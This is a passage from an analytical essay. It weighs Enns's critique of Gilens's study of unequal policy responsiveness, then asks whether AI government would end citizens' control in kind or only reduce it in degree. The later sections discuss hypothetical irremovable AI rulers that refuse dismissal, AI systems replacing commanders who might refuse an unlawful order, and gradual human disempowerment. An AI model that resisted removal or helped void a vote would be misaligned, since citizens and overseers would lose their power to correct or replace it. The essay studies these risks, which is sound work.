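Among the proposals that the affluent favor more than the poor do, 10 more pass when support among the poor is 20 points higher. The same is true among the proposals that the poor favor more. But if a researcher combines all 400 proposals and looks only at support among the poor, the poor seem to have no effect, because 40 percent of proposals pass whether that support is 30 percent, 50 percent (where 80 of 200 pass) or 70 percent.

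For the affluent, a straight line fitted to all four rows overstates how much adoptions rise with support. It gives 12 more adoptions for 20 more points of support, while the increase within each half of the table is 10.

Gilens's data have the same features. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent were keener on passed more often. He also kept only proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. This pushed the two sets of proposals further apart in their levels of support, because the keener group's support had to be above 10 percent and the other group's below 90 percent. Finally, his data contained more proposals that the affluent were keener on than proposals that the poor were keener on.

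Enns corrects for this by adding one variable, G, which is 1 if the affluent are keener on a proposal and 0 if the poor are:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(S / (1 − S)) + δG.

In the invented table, an equivalent correction to the straight line would give 10 more adoptions per 20 points of support for both groups. In the real data, the estimates of β change like this:

| | Gilens's model | With G added |
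|---|---|---|
| Poor (10th percentile) | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Affluent (90th percentile) | 0.46 | 0.31 |

As another correction, he paired each proposal that the affluent favored more with one that the poor favored more, so that both sets had the same spread of support, and dropped the unmatched proposals. The coefficient for the poor rose to 0.44 and the one for the affluent fell to 0.31, as Enns reports in the paper's supplement. The inequality that Gilens found therefore depends on how the two sets of proposals overlap.

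The method also produces implausible results for other groups. Using Gilens's data and only proposals on which men and women differed, Kopkin and Roberts found in 2023 that women's views had essentially no relationship with policy. Mathisen found in 2024 that the more women supported a proposal, the less likely it was to become policy. Yet women are more than half of the American population and more likely to vote than men. When Enns applied the same method to party supporters, the results suggested that policy had not responded to either Democrats or independents for more than two decades. His corrections removed these results for women and, apparently, for party supporters.

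### What equal influence means in the simulation

To test Gilens's method more directly, Enns generated 1,000 artificial data sets in which policy responded equally to the poor and the affluent, with a coefficient of 0.164 for each. He then analysed them as Gilens had analysed the real data. The typical coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found.

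This shows that Gilens's result could appear in a country whose policy responds equally to both groups, but only in a narrow sense of "equally". The simulated country also gives a bonus to every proposal that the affluent support more, because the real data show such a bonus. Enns estimates it (δ) at 1.18 in the model for the poor, which more than triples the odds of adoption. Without the bonus, the two groups would enter the simulation in nearly the same way, so selecting proposals with a gap between the groups should distort both coefficients about equally.

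A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog gave a simpler example of this. Suppose 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich favour one proposal, while 70 percent of the poor and 30 percent of the rich favour another. If politicians give both groups equal weight, each proposal has the same chance of passing. Someone who looked only at these two proposals would conclude that neither group had any influence, though both do.

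So the groups look unequal in the simulation because of the bonus. Enns has either refuted Gilens or only redescribed his finding, depending on what the bonus is.

Enns estimates that a proposal favoured by half of the poor has about a 20 percent chance of adoption if the affluent support it less than the poor do, and a 45 percent chance if the affluent support it more. Politicians who listen to the affluent could account for some of this difference, since the affluent support a proposal of the second kind much more strongly.

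But that explanation doesn't work when affluent support is held constant. A proposal that half of the affluent favour has about a 24 percent chance of being adopted if the poor like it more than the affluent do, and 38 percent if the poor like it less. Politicians who listened only to the affluent would treat both proposals alike, and politicians who listened to both groups would favour the one the poor like more. It seems unlikely that many politicians reject a proposal because poor people want it.

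Robert Erikson, a political scientist, suggested in 2015 that the policies poorer people want may be harder to pass, whoever politicians listen to. The obstacles may include organised business, the very rich, politicians' own opinions and the many points at which American institutions can block a change.

### Gelman's questions

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the same issue with Enns in an exchange printed in the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026). Gelman asks whether the political conclusions have changed much. If proposals do better when the affluent like them more than others do, he writes, that sounds close to what people already took from Gilens. He thinks most people understood "politicians listen to rich people" to mean that politicians listen to the rich more than to others, not that they ignore everyone else.

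Enns replies that many people did take the claim literally, and that it matters whether they are right. If policymakers ignore most voters completely, the general public can do nothing. He suggests that headlines to this effect may have discouraged people from voting or drawn them to populist candidates, though he doesn't test this.

Enns also doubts that the bonus benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of them and 6 percent of the poor favoured cutting 700 million dollars from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The bonus makes such a cut more likely to pass, even though roughly 83 percent of the affluent didn't want it. He asks how they can benefit from a rule that helps policies they overwhelmingly oppose.

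One of the blog's readers thought this was plainly an advantage for the affluent, and relative to the poor it is. The cut would go against the wishes of about 83 percent of the affluent and 94 percent of the poor. A government that adopts unpopular policies, but chooses the ones the affluent dislike least, treats both groups badly and the poor worse. Enns has a stronger argument when he says this doesn't show that the affluent influence policy. The same pattern would appear if hospital companies or a few billionaires made the decision and their wishes were slightly closer to those of the affluent than to those of the poor.

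A poor passenger may pay much the same fare next year whether the minister listens to affluent passengers or to a bus company that happens to agree with them. The difference matters more for what the passenger could do about it, because limits on lobbying might reduce the company's influence but not the influence of affluent passengers' votes.

Neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply to Enns's paper by early October 2026.

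### What the data cannot tell apart

Even if Gilens's figure of 0.02 for the poor is unreliable, Enns warns against replacing it with his own figure of 0.33 and concluding that policy does respond to the poor. He ran further simulations in which he decided whose views counted, and analysed the results with his own matching method.

| Whose views count in the simulated country | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
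|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly the same in all three countries. Even on proposals where the groups differ by more than 10 points, their views correlate at 0.60, so a group that politicians ignore still seems to have influence because it often agrees with the group they follow. The middle and the affluent are even harder to separate, because their views correlate at 0.94, which means that one group's views account for about 88 percent of the variation in the other's.

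Gilens and Page modelled several influences at once to deal with this overlap. A high correlation makes estimates less precise, as Gilens told Bashir, but doesn't bias them by itself. Bias can come from survey errors that affect both groups at once, such as question wording that pushes everyone towards "yes". Gilens and Page estimated how much of the overlap was due to such errors and removed it, which lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78 and made the groups look easier to tell apart. Enns finds that the results change considerably with the size of this correction, and thinks Gilens and Page's was almost certainly too large.

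These findings weaken Gilens's claim without supporting its opposite. Politicians could be listening to everyone or only to the affluent, and either would be compatible with the data. The data therefore can't show whether most Americans have plenty of influence or none.

### The very rich

Families at the 90th percentile also earn far less than the people usually called "the rich". An American family at that level had an income of $155,400 in 2022. Enns calculates that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, both on the same mid-range salary, would together have earned $157,718 in 2023–24. Few such families can afford donations large enough to get them access to politicians.

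Gilens and Page knew this and used the affluent as a stand-in for multimillionaires and billionaires, who they suspected held much of the influence they had found. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. However, the top 2 percent make up a fifth of the top 10 percent, which raises the first figure, and most of them are not multimillionaires either.

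Enns compares the public with people who were much richer. Page, Bartels and Seawright surveyed wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, and published answers to 66 policy questions. Enns finds a correlation of 0.67 between their views and those of the general public. If group A's views have a correlation of a with group B's, and group B's have a correlation of b with group C's, the correlation between A and C can be no higher than

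ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.94 for the affluent and the middle, and b = 0.67 for the middle and the very rich, the highest possible correlation between the affluent and the very rich is 0.88. The affluent would therefore have to be closer to the middle than to the very rich. The two correlations come from different questions asked in different years, so 0.88 is only a rough guide. Still, people whose views are so close to the middle's seem unlikely to represent the views of millionaires.

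Gilens's data provide almost no evidence about the influence of the very rich, and correcting his method doesn't change that. Enns thinks it entirely possible that the very rich have far more power than anyone else, perhaps at the expense of both middle-income and affluent citizens. Gelman likewise finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th income percentile and the very top. But he notes that rich donors couldn't win the latest New York mayoral election for Andrew Cuomo.

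### The public as a whole, and business

Because the data can't separate income groups, Enns treats the public as one group and compares its opinions with the positions of organised interests. The two are only weakly correlated, at −0.07 for business groups and 0.13 for mass organisations.

Enns puts the views of the general public, business groups and mass organisations on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates how strongly each predicts whether a proposal is adopted. The coefficient is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass organisations. Assuming the estimates are independent, the gap between the public and business groups is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to conclude that the public matters more. When Enns accounts for measurement error, the coefficient for the public is almost twice the one for business groups.

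This is much better evidence that American policy is not simply what business lobbies ask for than the comparison of income groups is. If public opinion did not help predict policy once the lobbies' positions were known, the first coefficient would be near zero.

This still doesn't prove that the public controls policy. Public opinion as a whole correlates at 0.95 with the views of the affluent, so politicians who listened only to the affluent would produce a similar figure. The survey questions came before the policy changes, so people weren't just approving of changes already made. But a president who wants a new law may spend months persuading the public before a pollster asks about it, and then sign it. A crisis could also shift the views of the public and politicians in the same direction.

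By Ingham's test, the public controls policy only if policy would have been different had the public wanted something different. Studies of new voters come closer to testing this, because the electorate changed before policy did. Enns himself says "we cannot know if this is the true model", although he thinks it fits what most earlier research found.

### Other legislatures and other countries

Researchers who used other American data have mostly found smaller differences between income groups than Gilens did. Larry Bartels found unequal responsiveness in the Senate but couldn't rule out that members of the House of Representatives responded equally to rich and poor constituents. Bhatti and Erikson repeated his Senate analysis with two much larger surveys and found no difference.

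Brunner, Ross and Washington used ballot results instead of surveys. They compared how California's legislators voted on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer people were less well represented. Ballot results are useful because voters have often thought about the question and politicians can see the result. A reader of Gelman's blog proposed using Swiss referendums in the same way. If voters overturn a law and poorer people were more likely to vote against it, parliament was probably closer to the rich on that issue.

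Outside the United States, the results also vary with the method. Studies of the Netherlands by Schakel (2021) and of Norway by Mathisen (2022) follow Gilens's approach and found that policy was much more responsive to the affluent. These findings don't by themselves show that the problem extends beyond American campaign finance, because selecting proposals that income groups support at different rates can cause the same distortion in any country where proposals that the affluent prefer are more likely to pass.

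Several other European studies use all the proposals and add the gap between rich and poor as a variable. Enns objects to this as well. If R is support among the rich and L is support among people on low incomes, the simplest such model is

Policy = α + γ(R − L) = α + γR − γL.

This forces the two groups to have equal and opposite effects. If γ is positive, the model will report that support from the poor makes a policy less likely, even if the data say nothing of the kind. Adding R as a separate variable with coefficient β gives

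Policy = α + (β + γ)R − γL,

which is just the ordinary model with both groups in it, and has the same difficulty telling them apart.

Elkjær and Iversen (2020), by contrast, is among the studies Enns lists as finding that policy is sometimes closer to what people with middle or even low incomes want than to what the affluent want. Studies that share a method can also share its mistakes, so the European findings' agreement with Gilens adds less support than it seems to, though the findings may still be right. Enns recommends other kinds of evidence, such as field experiments and studies that link donations to what legislators do afterwards.

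### Proposals that nobody raises

All these comparisons are limited to proposals that somebody has already made. Political scientists have long argued that power also includes *agenda-setting*, or deciding which questions come up at all. For example, a bus company that can keep a proposal for lower fares out of public debate doesn't have to defeat it in a vote.

This could make citizens look far more successful than they are. Suppose middle-income people want 100 policy changes, and the very rich support 60 of them and oppose 40. If the very rich keep 30 of those 40 from coming up, pollsters will ask only about the other 70 and find that the two groups agree on 60 of them, or 86 percent. If middle-income people then win half of the 10 open disagreements, the two groups will seem equally influential, even though middle-income people got only 5 of the 40 changes that the very rich opposed.

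Enns acknowledged in 2015 that something like this could explain why the middle and the affluent seem to agree so much, and that Gilens's data can't test it. On Gelman's blog, a reader who has worked in a neighbouring field suggested that a proposal gets a serious hearing only if some faction of the richest 1 percent supports it. Politics would then consist largely of disputes among the very rich, though other people's votes could still decide who wins. The reader offered this as a guess based on watching politics, and asked what research could show that it is an illusion.

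Gilens's list includes some proposals that Congress never debated, because pollsters also ask about ideas that politicians refuse to consider. He counts those ideas as defeated when they are not adopted. But pollsters rarely ask about a change that no politician, journalist or campaigner has mentioned, or about a tax break that benefits two companies. Business may have the most influence over narrow measures like that tax break, since few voters ever hear of them.

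*Hijacking the Agenda*, a 2021 book by Enns, Christopher Witko and others, explains how resources help some groups decide what Congress discusses. According to Enns, it also shows that even the least advantaged can influence that choice. Bus passengers may therefore face two separate tasks, getting a lower fare discussed and winning the vote on it, and a high responsiveness score would not show whether they can do the first.

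## Whether AI rule would change control in kind or in degree

Nobody can tell from the American data how much influence ordinary citizens have over policy, so nobody can say exactly how much an AI government would take from them. But we can still ask whether the change would be in kind or in degree. A *change in kind* would end a relation of control or begin a new one, while a *change in degree* would strengthen or weaken an existing one.

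### Three governments compared

The table below compares elected government with the two kinds of AI government in the million-voter example, assuming that a legal power to dismiss an AI system would work in practice.

No country has tried either sort of AI government, but a few people have proposed AI systems for political office. Supporters put forward Alisa, a Russian voice assistant, for the 2018 presidential election, and the creator of SAM, a New Zealand chatbot, hoped to enter it in the 2020 parliamentary election. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister. The last column shows where each belongs.

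| | One citizen's decisiveness | A majority's power to replace whoever decides | Responsiveness | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 1 in 57,000 | Certain, if its members vote together | Real but slow, and perhaps greater for the affluent | Albania, with Diella |
| Removable AI government | 1 in 57,000, if citizens vote on AI systems as they now vote on parties | Certain, if its members vote together | Could be higher or lower than now | Alisa and SAM, if they had won office |
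| Irremovable AI government | 0 | None | Anything from none to complete | None |

One citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote under a removable AI government depends on the rule for dismissing it. If dismissal needed two thirds of the votes, and forecasters still expected 51 percent in favour with a standard deviation of 2 points, her chance would be about 1 in a billion billion. She would be practically as powerless as under an AI system that nobody could remove. Yet 666,668 citizens who agreed could still dismiss the government. An individual's chance of deciding the vote can therefore fall almost to zero while a group keeps its power, so that chance is a poor guide to whether the group has power.

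Responsiveness might improve under either sort of AI government. Slater (2025) points out in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that an AI system could notice a change in public opinion at any time, give everyone's views equal weight and change policy at once. Elected governments often take years to do this. But Lechterman's algocrat, which follows its own judgement of what is just, could fail to respond to public opinion at all. Under an AI government that citizens could not remove, how far policy followed opinion would depend entirely on how its designers had built it.

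### Chatbot candidates and a virtual minister

Neither Alisa nor SAM appeared on the ballot, because Russia and New Zealand allow only people to stand. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott got round the same rule by standing himself, under the name AI Steve, and promising to let a chatbot's users decide his policies. He won 179 votes. If he had won, he would have held the seat himself and could have broken his promise.

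Rama promised much more for Diella. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, and his government gave no details of how people would oversee it. Diella's title on the Council of Ministers' website, as reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

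Legally, however, two presidential decrees of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged these provisions in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the decrees created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

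The Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to the news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the Court found that nothing in the decrees appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as an AI platform that helps officials process procurement data faster and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. It added that the use of a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power.

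The Court decided the case mainly on procedure. The provisions concerned only the prime minister and set no general rules, so the Court could not review them as it reviews laws, and the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between institutions. Two dissenting judges thought the Court should have ruled on the substance, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image. The decrees remain in force, but on the majority's reading they did not make Diella a minister.

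Diella is therefore closer to an AI adviser than to an AI government, because Albanian voters can remove Rama, who is legally responsible for it. Much of its recorded work is clerical. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes a video message about a procurement reform, in which the avatar gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents issued through the government's online portal.

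A court might also switch Diella off. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued for 1 million euros because she agreed to appear as an assistant on the portal, not as a minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

A system's legal status doesn't show how much officials rely on it. If officials approved every winner the software picked, it would have great influence over tenders but no legal power, and they would still be free to stop relying on it.

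### The case that control would change only in degree

Unelected officials already make many important decisions. Central bankers set interest rates that affect what homeowners pay, regulators decide which medicines people may buy, and judges strike down laws. The bus passenger has no vote on any of these decisions. If a judge ruled that the transport act did not allow the minister to cut fares, she would pay 3 euros again, even if most voters supported the cut.

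Some of these arrangements are very hard for any majority to change. The European Central Bank's mandate is part of the European Union's treaties, which can be amended only if all 27 member states agree. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish certain basic principles, such as the protection of human dignity. People who call Germany a democracy evidently accept that a democracy can put some decisions out of an ordinary majority's reach.

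The individual citizen would also have very little to lose. Even if she votes in fifteen elections as close as the one between A and B, her chance of ever deciding one is only about 1 in 3,800. It is hard to believe that so small a chance makes the difference between controlling her government and not controlling it.

On this view, citizens have long had little say in politics. Handing politics to AI would give them even less say, and on more subjects, but the change would be in degree rather than in kind.

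### The case that control would change in kind

Elected legislatures can rewrite the mandates of most unelected bodies. Congress created the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, by an ordinary law in 1913 and could abolish it by another. Constitutional amendments can override even the Supreme Court. The Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and an amendment allowed such a tax in 1913. Germans cannot amend away their constitution's basic principles, but the constitution mentions the possibility that they will adopt a new one.

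Under an irremovable AI government, no law, amendment or new constitution would change who decides. That fits the definition of a change in kind, because every majority would lose a power it now has over the government.

Unelected bodies also change from within, which an AI system may not. Central bankers retire, and elected politicians usually help choose their successors. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government agencies as places where officials with different perspectives and incentives contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this capacity for internal resistance. A transport official who thinks a fare order is unlawful can refuse to carry it out, tell a journalist or resign. If a single AI system did all the ministry's work, there would be no officials there to resist in these ways.

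This last difference is less certain than the one about mandates. Designers could set several AI systems to check one another, although systems built on the same model might miss the same errors. Human agencies don't always resist either, and some become too friendly with the companies they regulate. But even the best-designed set of irremovable systems would not restore the power to rewrite a mandate.

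### How each side could reject the other's test

The two sides disagree partly because one judges control by how much a single citizen's action could change, while the other judges it by whether any number of citizens acting together could replace whoever makes the decisions.

By the individual test, a military coup also takes almost nothing from a citizen, since it reduces a 1 in 57,000 chance to zero. Most people would say that a coup takes a great deal from them. A defender of the test can answer that coups are bad because generals govern badly and set themselves above everybody else, and that an AI system need not do either. This is consistent, but it implies that even under the generals, citizens would have almost no reason to regret the loss of elections itself. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to look for a kind of control that decisiveness doesn't measure.

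The collective test has a different weakness. It counts people as having a power however unlikely they are to use it. If citizens could dismiss an AI system only with 99 percent of the vote, the system would count as removable, although they would almost certainly be stuck with it and the power might be of little use to any one of them.

The test also gives an odd result for *lottocracy*, a system that the philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed and Slater discusses. Guerrero would give each subject, such as farming or tax, its own legislature of about 300 citizens chosen by lot. They would serve three years, with 100 replaced each year. He hopes this would make it harder for rich people to buy influence, because each member would have only a small say over one subject for a short time.

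In a country of a million citizens with twenty such legislatures, 100,000 seats would open over fifty years. A citizen would have about a 1 in 10 chance of getting one, which would give her one of 300 votes. That is far more individual power than a voter has. But no majority could vote the members out, so a majority would have no more power to replace its lawmakers under lottocracy than under irremovable AI. As Slater reports, the political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that lottocracy seems to endorse "rule of the minority."

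Most people would probably still see an important difference between the two systems. Under lottocracy, citizens fill the seats and leave them after three years, and the public could keep the power to bring back elections. So the collective test works better if it asks both whether citizens could dismiss the people now in office and whether they could change the whole system. With that correction, the 99 percent rule shows that the distinction between removable and irremovable AI may sometimes matter very little in practice, but not that there is no distinction.

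### An AI system with some of the seats

An AI system might also take over only part of a parliament. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions AI should have voting power in politics, and refuses to rule the idea out in advance. An AI voter might process more information than a human one or represent future generations. One possible objection Lebrun lists is that citizens must be able to revoke a decision-maker's authority and demand a justification from it.

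Take a parliament of 101 members in which AI systems hold k seats permanently. If they all vote against a bill, the human members need 51 votes to pass it, which is a share of

51 / (101 − k)

of their own number. The share rises quickly as k increases:

| Permanent AI seats | Human members | Share of human members needed to outvote the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 91 | 56% |
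| 30 | 71 | 72% |
| 50 | 51 | 100% |
| 51 | 50 | Impossible |

The human members' control weakens by degrees as AIs take up to 50 seats, and it ends when they take the fifty-first. Those who see only a change in degree can say that the fifty-first seat makes hardly any difference, since 51 politicians almost never agree unanimously on anything important. Their opponents can say that with 50 AI seats the 51 human members could still win if they all agreed, but with 51 AI seats even unanimous agreement would not be enough. A long series of changes in degree can therefore end in a change in kind, and people may not notice much difference when it happens.

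The survey that found 51 percent of Europeans in favour of replacing some politicians with AI was about an arrangement like this. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about having fewer members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Support reached 66 percent in Spain. If the university divided its sample evenly, it had about 250 respondents in each country, so a national figure could easily be off by six points either way.

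Two years earlier, the same university had asked Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI system make important decisions about running their country, and 25 percent did. The two results don't show that support doubled, because the later question also included a cut in the number of politicians, which some people might have welcomed whoever got the seats.

Neither question distinguished between AI systems that citizens could remove and ones they couldn't. Someone who wanted ten AI seats that parliament could cancel next year would have given the same answer as someone who wanted ten permanent ones. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether people would give up the power to reverse that decision.

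### An AI system that always does what most people want

The hardest case for the view that control would end is an AI system that nobody can remove but that always follows the majority. Slater imagines a similar system, called Landru after a computer in *Star Trek*. It collects the public's views through surveys or social media and proposes policies that people generally find far better than those of their politicians. The politicians begin to copy its proposals. When one of them later goes against its advice, with bad results, outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything from then on. It keeps drawing on their wishes and values. The case is hardest if we also assume that no later referendum can reverse the first.

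If most of Landru's citizens want a 2-euro bus fare, they pay 2 euros, and if they change their minds overnight, the fare changes in the morning. They don't depend on anyone's kindness for this, as they would under an autocrat who follows the polls but could stop tomorrow. A machine designed to follow the polls is more like a drinks machine, where the person who presses the button controls which drink comes out. It would be strange to deny that she has control just because the machine has no choice. A machine designed to follow people's preferences can therefore give them control, at least over whatever the design covers.

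But a system like Landru can be irremovable and also follow every wish of the majority only as long as the majority never wants it gone. If most people did want it gone and it shut down, it would have been removable after all. If it carried on, it would no longer be doing what most people want. Citizens under such a system would control policies such as bus fares, but they wouldn't control who sets them.

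This exception would affect more than whether to switch Landru off. A majority might want parliament to debate bus fares again, or want each town to set its own. Either change would require Landru to give up some power. If it refused all such requests, citizens would choose policies but not how policies are made.

"What most people want" is also less definite than the case suggests, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or reject every part of a programme that they accept as a whole. Somebody has to choose the rule Landru applies in these situations, and that person would settle some of its policies in advance.

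Slater supposes that Landru's laws are those the public would favour under ideal conditions, with full information, time to deliberate and an unlimited ability to foresee consequences. If Landru charged 3 euros for a bus ride when 70 percent of people wanted to pay 2, they might agree with the fare if they knew more, or Landru might have made a mistake, and they couldn't tell which from the fare alone. This version of Landru would fail Ingham's test of popular control even on bus fares, because what people would want if they were better informed isn't always what they want now.

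### Who can alter the design

Even an AI system that followed citizens' actual opinions perfectly would give them less control if one engineer could make it follow her orders instead. Even if she never used that power, she would be like Pettit's kindly master, who could interfere whenever he chose.

Albania shows why people might worry about AI rule. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella, an AI minister meant to fight corruption in public procurement, is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The investigation doesn't establish that anyone tampered with Diella. But bidders who trusted the software because it has no friends or relatives to favor would still have to trust the people who maintain it.

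If nobody could alter Landru, citizens would keep their control over fares however their wishes changed, but they would lose it if a fault made the system misread the surveys. If a majority could alter Landru's design, that majority could make the system hand power back, so it would be a removable AI government.

Slater argues that even if the system never failed, a society would lack the *authorization* it needs to be autonomous. He illustrates this with an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked. Her employer could reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have ordered the same furniture himself. If he had told her to make such decisions, she would not have wronged him, but he might still feel that he had played too small a part in them. Slater would let AI systems draft policies as long as the community can authorize them, perhaps by a vote, and understands them well enough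 to do so.

Requiring citizens' authorization would also restore control, because they could vote no. But people can have either one without the other. An employer who never approves his assistant's orders but can sack her has control, in a broad sense, over what she buys. Landru's citizens authorized its rule once and then couldn't withdraw their authorization, and later generations would never have authorized it at all.

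### Whether standards for human rulers apply to algorithms

Some people would say that Landru had no right to rule, however good its policies were. Philosophers call the right to rule *legitimacy* and rule by algorithms *algocracy*. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) modelled his argument on Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. He doubted that either resisting algorithmic decision-making or accommodating it would succeed without risking other things we value. He ended by warning that we may be creating processes that limit people's opportunities to take part in decisions. In reply, *Legitimacy and automated decisions* says that the threat has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still seem to have good reasons to use algorithms to support their decisions.

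Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument oversimplifies. He reads Danaher as arguing that algocracy is illegitimate because its decisions are opaque, so the public cannot follow the reasons for them. Volkov replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers fail to meet their obligations to the public or violate its rights. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so he concludes that the standards people use to judge human governments don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force.

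If a minister raises the bus fare to 4 euros and refuses to explain why, she denies passengers an explanation she owes them, and she may be hiding a favour to the bus company. Passengers know just as little if an algorithm raises the fare and nobody can work out why. But an algorithm, like a thermometer, doesn't seem to owe them an explanation, so it hasn't wronged them as the minister has.

Volkov finds the existing arguments against the legitimacy of algocracy thin and thinks that people who feel it is illegitimate need new ones, but he does not claim that it is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) also argues that critics of automated decision systems have largely appealed to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

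His argument is more convincing about the algorithm than about the people around it. Somebody has to put an algorithm in charge of bus fares, and that person has obligations. If parliament owes passengers reasons for their fares, it may fail them by letting a system that nobody can explain set those fares. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view: officials remain responsible for whatever they do through AI and can't use the technology as an excuse. The ordinary standards could therefore still apply in full under a removable AI government, because some human body could overrule the system and has chosen not to.

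Volkov's point has more force when applied to an irremovable AI system with no owner. Once the people who installed it have died, nobody may owe the passenger an explanation. But this hardly counts in the system's favour. If she asks why the fare went up and nobody has a duty to answer her, she has lost something that citizens under an elected government at least have a claim to. She could complain that no one answers to her any more, even if the algorithm has broken no obligation. This may be one of the new arguments Volkov is asking for.

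He could also be right about legitimacy without affecting the dispute about control. A flood that cuts off the only road out of a village violates nobody's rights, but the villagers still lose control over whether they can leave. Similarly, whether 500,001 citizens can dismiss their government doesn't depend on whether it owes them anything.

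## Whether citizens could take power back from an AI government

Suppose 600,000 of a country's million voters choose to dismiss the AI system that has set bus fares, taxes and police budgets for ten years. Under a removable AI government, that vote legally ends its rule. But to remove it in practice, technicians have to cut its access to the ministries, officials have to take over its work, and the police and army have to obey those officials. If enough of these people refuse, or if machines have replaced them, the citizens can't enforce their right to dismiss the government.

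### What makes a losing government leave

Elected governments could also ignore a vote that removes them, but in established democracies they rarely do. The political scientist Adam Przeworski explained in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that a party that gives up office has a fair chance of winning it back in a few years, while a party that fights to stay may lose everything. This reason is much weaker for an AI government that voters dismiss for good, because the people who profit from it can't hope to bring it back at the next election.

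When a ruler refuses to go, the outcome depends on who keeps obeying him. In Serbia in 2000, Slobodan Milošević would not accept that he had lost the presidency. Coal miners went on strike, crowds filled Belgrade, and most of the police did not defend him. He gave up within two weeks of the vote. In Myanmar in 2021, the army seized power after a party it opposed had won an election. Huge numbers of doctors, teachers and civil servants stopped work, but most soldiers obeyed their generals, who stayed in power.

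Suppose a president needs twenty army commanders to help him annul an election, each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop him. If they decide independently, his chance of success is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. If AI systems that always obey him replace fifteen of the commanders, his chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If they replace all twenty, his chance is 100 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing any of them still leaves fewer people who might refuse.

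### The argument that people would lose power gradually

AI could also weaken this kind of enforcement slowly, without anybody planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims, which in simplified form are:

1. Governments, economies and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
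3. If the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them of both kinds.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to affect what happens, or even to meet their basic needs.

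When a state depends on its citizens' work for tax revenue, it can gain by helping them. Suppose a city spends 50 million euros a year on cheaper buses, which let people reach better jobs and raise total wages by 200 million. If the state takes 30 percent of wages in tax, it gets 60 million back, so even a government that didn't care about passengers would want the buses. If AI did most of the work and the buses raised wages by only 40 million, the state would get back 12 million and lose 38 million. The passengers would still have their votes, but the government would no longer have this financial reason to please them.

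States depend on citizens for more than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government recruits its soldiers and police from the population, and if it mistreats that population too badly, those forces might turn on it or stand aside while others overthrow it. It also needs officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, and could help the police predict protests and stop them before they grow.

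Votes could matter less under an AI government even if officials counted ballots as they do now, though this isn't obvious. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government would lose less by taking away people's rights if it needed those people less. They also expect politicians to rely on AI systems to advise them on laws, draft the laws and even tell them what the law is. Citizens might then keep voting for politicians who decide little.

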